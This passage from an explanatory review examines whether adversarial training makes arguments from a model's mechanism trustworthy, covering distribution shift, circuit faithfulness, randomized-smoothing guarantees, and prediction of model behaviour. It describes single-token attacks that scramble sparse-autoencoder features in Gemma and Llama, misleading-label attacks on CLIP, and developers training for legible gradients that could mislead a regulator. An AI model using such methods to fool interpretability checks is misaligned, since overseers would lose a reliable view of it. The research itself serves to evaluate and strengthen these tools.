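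For most shifts, models' robust accuracy on shifted images had an almost perfectly linear relationship with their robust accuracy on ordinary ones. *RobustBench* had found similar trends, but for only 39 models and three shifts, as Li and colleagues note on the benchmark's website. The slopes are often shallow. For fog on ImageNet, ten extra points of robust accuracy on ordinary images come with only about one extra point on foggy ones. Extending the trend to a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images gives an average robust accuracy of only 43% on shifted ones. This prediction applies to methods like the existing ones, and Li and colleagues identify a few training methods that might beat it.

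The predictions are least reliable for some of the shifts that would be most useful to predict. The linear relationship was much weaker for ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary ResNet-50s misclassify, and for the renditions of CIFAR-10's classes.

Adversarial training made accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images easier to predict from accuracy on clean ones. Under some kinds of noise, clean accuracy explained almost none of the variation in standard models' accuracy on noisy images, but about 80% of it for robust models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to such corruption. That complicates Moayeri and colleagues' comparison with ImageNet-C, where greater resistance to noise could have offset other losses.

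These figures don't show which features a model uses. A model may lose accuracy on ObjectNet because it relied on kitchen backgrounds to recognize kettles, or because its training images never included a kettle from below.

### Vision-language models and misleading labels

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared 22 vision-language models, including ordinary versions of CLIP and six adversarially fine-tuned ones. Some test images showed objects with the wrong word attached, such as a cat with a label reading "dog". Others came from ImageNet-A or from an image generator prompted to combine unusual details, such as green dogs wearing clothes in fog.

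The robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary ones on most of these tests, despite comparable accuracy on standard ImageNet. Their accuracy averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels. Heat maps suggested that adversarial fine-tuning spread the model's attention more smoothly over the image without ending its reliance on written words.

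Written words are much like the backgrounds in Moayeri and colleagues' tests. A label covers many pixels with strong contrast, so an attacker limited to small pixel changes can't erase it, and training against that attacker doesn't teach the model to ignore the label. SigLIP2, a newer family of models without adversarial fine-tuning, did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may explain this, but SigLIP2 also differs from CLIP in its training objective.

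The comparison doesn't establish that the attacks used in fine-tuning caused the robust models' losses, because fine-tuning can make a broadly trained model forget things even without attacks. Testing a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on the same images without attacks would separate the two effects.

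## Does adversarial training make an argument from mechanism more trustworthy?

Adversarial training probably makes an argument from mechanism somewhat more trustworthy for inputs very close to the tested ones. There is little evidence that it helps for inputs further away, and nobody appears to have tested the question directly.

Suppose someone studies how a classifier recognises crocodiles and concludes that it will recognise them in photographs it has not been tested on. This argument from mechanism depends on four premises.

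1. The description of the mechanism is faithful, meaning that the parts it names really produce the answers on the tested photographs.
2. The description leaves out nothing that matters, such as another route to the answer that the tested photographs never trigger.
3. The mechanism responds to untested photographs as it did to tested ones.
4. The features it uses stay tied to the right answer. A riverbank detector may work exactly as described and still miss a crocodile in a zoo.

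If each of the four premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%. Raising one premise's chance to 95% would increase this to 49%. Adversarial training therefore can't make the argument much more trustworthy unless it supports several premises or the others are already well supported.

### Is the description faithful?

In the matched GPT-2 models described earlier, the robust model needed far fewer connections than the standard one to reach 90% or 95% faithfulness. But Elimadi also found that with only about 64 to 512 connections, the standard model's circuits reproduced more of the behaviour. A person has the best chance of reading circuits of this size, so a brief description of the robust model would leave out more of the behaviour than one of the standard model.

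Small differences in faithfulness may also be noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated that changing only the sample of test prompts can shift a circuit's score by a median of 5.6 percentage points. Elimadi's two models differed by 4 points at 1,000 connections, which could be chance, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and circuits differ.

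A higher faithfulness score doesn't always mean a better circuit either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by automated methods, and sometimes the more faithful circuit performed worse on held-out inputs. In one group of these misranked pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 points.

A component's meaning can remain ambiguous even when an explanation of it gets a perfect score. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". A researcher could label it "doctor" or "male", and no training sentence would distinguish the two labels. That would take a sentence unlike the training data,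 such as one about a female doctor, for which the labels imply different translations. Adversarial training wouldn't distinguish them either, because no small perturbation turns a sentence about a doctor into one about a nurse.

Researchers can stabilise a description more directly by changing the method that finds it. Circuit-finding algorithms often return a different circuit when a few examples are swapped for equivalent ones. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing algorithm many times, and in each run they delete each example from the dataset with probability p. They keep a component only if more than a fraction τ of the runs include it.

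Suppose someone then edits r of the examples. A run deletes all r of them with probability pʳ, in which case the edits don't affect that run. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. With p at 0.9 and τ at 0.95, five edits can lower a share from 95% to 54% at worst, so most runs still include the component. On images unlike the original dataset, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. The method doesn't require changing the model, so it can find stable circuits without reducing the model's accuracy.

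### Does the description leave anything out?

The best theoretical reason to think adversarial training makes an argument from mechanism more trustworthy is feature purification. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right about it, adversarial training removes a part of each neuron that a description based on ordinary photographs would miss.

But a description can omit other things. A circuit with 95% average faithfulness might reproduce the behaviour fully on 95 of 100 prompts and not at all on the other five. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that averages hide such failures, and cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) in which circuits did poorly on adversarially chosen test examples. A model may also have more than one circuit for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this "circuit non-uniqueness" when each circuit is faithful across the whole task, and calls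 it strong when the circuits share few connections. An accurate description of one circuit would then leave out the others, and one of those might take over on a new input.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes 270 small transformers trained to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training strings equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the parentheses must also pair up properly. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but nobody could have told from those answers which rule it followed.

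The team then tested strings such as "))((", on which the rules disagree. Some models counted and others checked the nesting. A small group did neither, and answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening parenthesis. These models can't have used this rule on strings like those in training, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. The team suspects that they learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on strings of that kind.

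Adversarial training might not remove such a leftover. It penalises a model for changing its answer near the training examples, and a circuit that is inactive throughout that neighbourhood adds nothing to the loss. Weight decay, a routine penalty that keeps weights small, seemed to help. Only one-layer models trained without it fell back on the crude rule.

### How far does a guarantee reach?

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a model will treat new inputs as it treated tested ones. Randomized smoothing, the averaging method described earlier, does guarantee that the answer stays the same within a certain distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula for that distance. Suppose the noise level σ is 0.5, and the network puts 99% of an image's noisy copies in one class and 1% in the runner-up. The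 radius is then

$$r = \frac{0.5}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.99)-\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\big) \approx 0.25\times(2.33+2.33) \approx 1.16$$

in ℓ2 distance. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

Now take two unrelated colour photographs, 224 pixels on a side, whose pixel values differ by 0.35 in root mean square. They have 150,528 values each, so the distance between them is

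$$0.35\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 136$$

The guarantee around the first photograph covers less than 1% of the way to the second.

A cleverer proof would not extend the guarantee beyond r, because Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than r, some network has the same class probabilities at the original image but gives a different smoothed answer after the perturbation. Extending the guarantee requires more knowledge of the network, more agreement among the noisy copies, or more noise. Agreement alone is not enough, because to reach halfway to the other photograph with σ at 0.5, the network would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, and nobody could run enough copies to check. More noise makes the image harder to recognise, as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show.

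| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Images classified correctly with a guarantee to that radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

Pixel distance is also the wrong measure for most new inputs. An argument from mechanism depends on the model treating two photographs of crocodiles alike and a photograph of a truck differently, but the two crocodile photographs can be as far apart in pixels as a crocodile and a truck. When they are, any ball around one crocodile photograph that contains the other also contains the truck.

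The guarantee also covers only the answer, while the argument depends on the mechanism staying the same. The theorem holds for any network inside the average, even one that recognises a crocodile by its teeth in one image and by the water in a nearly identical one.

One could smooth an internal unit instead. Cohen and colleagues mention a more general result for any function h with values between 0 and 1. If ĥ is the average of h over noisy copies of the input, then Φ⁻¹(ĥ) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. With σ at 0.5, a unit whose smoothed activation is 0.9 must stay above 0.5 for every input change smaller than 0.64. This would make a claim such as "the tooth detector is active" provably stable, but over an even shorter distance, and the claim would describe an average over many runs of the network, not any single run. Anani and colleagues cite Hadad and others (2026), who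 use formal verification to certify that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input.

Beyond those distances the only evidence is experimental, and it is mixed even for standard models. In the parenthesis transformers, some attention heads track where a string breaks the nesting rule. Of the heads that did this on familiar strings, 77% also did it on unfamiliar ones. But the effect of deleting a head on the model's answers for familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the effect for unfamiliar ones.

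### Do the features stay tied to the right answer?

Adversarial training may weaken this premise, since ℓ2-robust image classifiers tend to rely more on backgrounds. A description of such a model could be faithful, complete and stable, and the model would still fail when the background changed.

Methods that tidy up the description can hide this problem. In Anani and colleagues' example, the certified circuit for "African crocodile" is 94% accurate. It keeps neurons that respond to teeth and drops one that responds to birds, because whether that neuron appears in the circuit depends on which photographs are used. But the bird neuron is still in the full model, and if the model uses birds as evidence of crocodiles, it will continue to do so. A water neuron could also easily pass the stability test if nearly every crocodile photograph in the dataset shows water.

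### Anyone can train for legible gradients

A critic can object that meaningful-looking gradients are poor evidence of a meaningful mechanism, because developers can train a model directly to produce such gradients, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did with edge maps.

The best reply is that adversarial training doesn't reward legibility, so legible gradients are a by-product and carry some information about the mechanism. Training directly for perceptually aligned gradients has also produced real robustness so far. The reply works as long as nobody selects models by how their gradients look. Suppose that 90% of models with a sound mechanism have legible gradients, and 10% of the rest do. Seeing a legible gradient then multiplies the odds of a sound mechanism by 9. If developers train for legibility and the share among models without a sound mechanism rises to 80%, the same observation multiplies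 the odds by only 1.1.

How far to trust such an argument therefore depends largely on who is explaining the model to whom. An engineer who wants to understand their own network has no reason to fake its gradients. A company reporting to a regulator might, so the regulator would do better to ask for tests that the company did not train for, such as new attacks or images that people have to identify.

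### The deployed model is usually a different one

Another objection is that an explanation of a robust model may not apply to the standard models that people mostly use. The parenthesis experiment suggests that this is a serious problem, because explanations may not carry over even between two standard models. Among transformers with two or three layers, the rule that a model learned depended partly on the random seed. The models were trained on the same kind of data and were almost equally accurate on it, so nobody could have used a model's design or test score to predict its rule.

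One reply is to deploy the robust model and accept its lower accuracy. Where accuracy matters, it is better to make the robust model by fine-tuning the standard one, which should preserve more of the mechanism than training from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li found that most neurons kept similar weights in such an experiment, but Elimadi's comparison of models fine-tuned from the same network showed that some differences remain.

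Researchers can also check whether a particular finding from the robust model holds in the standard model. Once they know where the robust model stores some intermediate result, they can look for the same result in the standard model, copy it from one run to another, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If it does, the robust model has supplied the hypothesis, and the evidence comes from the standard model, which is the one deployed.

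### Small changes can fool the tools

A robust model is of limited use if the method for interpreting it is fragile. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how fragile sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are on three language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. They changed a single token in a sentence and compared the most active SAE features before and after.

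In the main example, which used Gemma 2 9B and a set of harmful requests, the attack left only 20% to 30% of the original features among the most active. When the aim was to imitate an unrelated sentence, one token could nearly double the number of features the input shared with that sentence. The attack could also switch off about 90% of the individual features the team selected.

The language models themselves seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect one broad concept, such as whether a request was harmful, from the model's activations. After the attacks, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This suggests the SAE is more fragile than the model it describes, though a probe for one broad concept could miss many finer changes.

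Li and colleagues reply that the result should not count as a verdict against SAEs. Their attacks could help researchers find and discard unreliable features. The experiment also assumes that changing one token changes the meaning only a little, which isn't always true. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and the features ought to change when it does.

Synonyms avoid most of that difficulty. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the most active features fell to between 66% and 73%, but none of the selected individual features switched on or off. An explanation based on a few strongly active features may therefore still hold after ordinary rewording, but one that depends on the full list of most active features probably won't.

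A harder problem is that a feature's meaning may depend on the data used to train the SAE. Lee and colleagues describe a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat conversations but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. They judge four families of interpretability methods by whether the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and conclude that none yet meets all three standards.

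Robust training of the language model might make the SAE's readings more stable, but nobody seems to have tried Li and colleagues' attacks on a robust model. The training that Elimadi used would probably have only a modest effect, because it moved each token's embedding by at most 10% of the average embedding's length, and swapping one token for another usually moves the embedding much further.

### Does knowing a mechanism predict behaviour?

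The most direct test is by Huang and colleagues, introduced at the start. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the familiar procedure is still running. They compared it with the model's confidence and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the scores below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task and change to the input | Model's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
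|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within two bounds? New currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object identification. Names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts. Different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam. Distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction. Reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

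Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings tested. Its advantage was large in the first two tasks above, where earlier research had worked out the mechanism, and small in the last two, where the team had only a partial account of it. We would expect this pattern if the advantage came from knowing the mechanism.

High scores on familiar inputs can be misleading. On the price task, the probe scored 0.96 with familiar prompts but 0.63 with the new currency format. Probes learn whatever correlates with correct answers in the training set, and much of that no longer helps identify correct answers when the prompts change.

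However, faithfulness alone wasn't enough for good predictions. Some internal values in the early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. An accurate account of a mechanism's early steps can't reveal a failure that happens later.

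In the parenthesis experiment, the researchers made their predictions before testing the models on unfamiliar input, which is closer to what an argument from mechanism should allow. Models with heads that tracked the nesting on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But when the team deleted those heads, they found that some kinds had been suppressing the rule. The heads were a sign that a model followed the rule, and anyone who took them for the cause would have made the right prediction for the wrong reason. Such a sign is reliable only for models similar to those in which researchers checked it, and adversarial training might break the link between the heads and the rule.

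Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested whether a network that uses the same circuits across familiar kinds of images will also do well on a new kind. They extracted a circuit for each class in each kind of image, measured the similarity between pairs of circuits on a scale from 0 to 1, and computed

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii}}_{\text{same class}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} S_{ij}}_{\text{different classes}}$$

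where c is the number of classes and S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one kind of image and the circuit for class j in another. If the "dog" circuits for photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, as do those for every other class, and circuits for different classes average 0.3, the score is 0.5.

For 48 networks on PACS, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on the kind of image left out of training was 0.88. Ranking the networks by their accuracy on the kinds of images used in training gave 0.73, so the circuits added information, but less than a reader might assume from the 0.88 alone. The score also needs several kinds of images to compare. With only one, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52. The score ranks networks against each other, and Banerjee and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't show that any individual answer is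 correct.

### Has anyone compared robust and standard models?

None of these experiments compares adversarially trained models with standard ones. Huang and colleagues mainly used one language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The parenthesis transformers varied in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. Banerjee and colleagues compared four training methods. One of them, DANN, has "adversarial" in its full name, but its adversary predicts which kind of image the network was given and doesn't perturb anything. Elimadi did compare matched robust and standard models, but measured how well circuits reproduced behaviour on familiar prompts.

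Researchers could make this comparison with existing models and methods by applying counterfactual simulation to Elimadi's two models. They could use the naming task with reworded prompts or names from another language, and test which model's mechanism better predicts its mistakes. They would also need to test how well each model's confidence score predicts its mistakes. If robust training improved both predictors equally, the robust model would be more predictable, but knowing its mechanism would add nothing extra.

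For images, Alhamoud and colleagues have already trained standard and robust ResNet-50s on PACS, and the robust ones were about 5 points less accurate on new kinds of images. If Banerjee and colleagues' score tracks accuracy here as it did for their 48 networks, the robust networks should score lower, which would mean that their circuits are less consistent across kinds of images or less distinct between classes. A higher score would mean that robust training had made the mechanism more consistent without making the answers more reliable.
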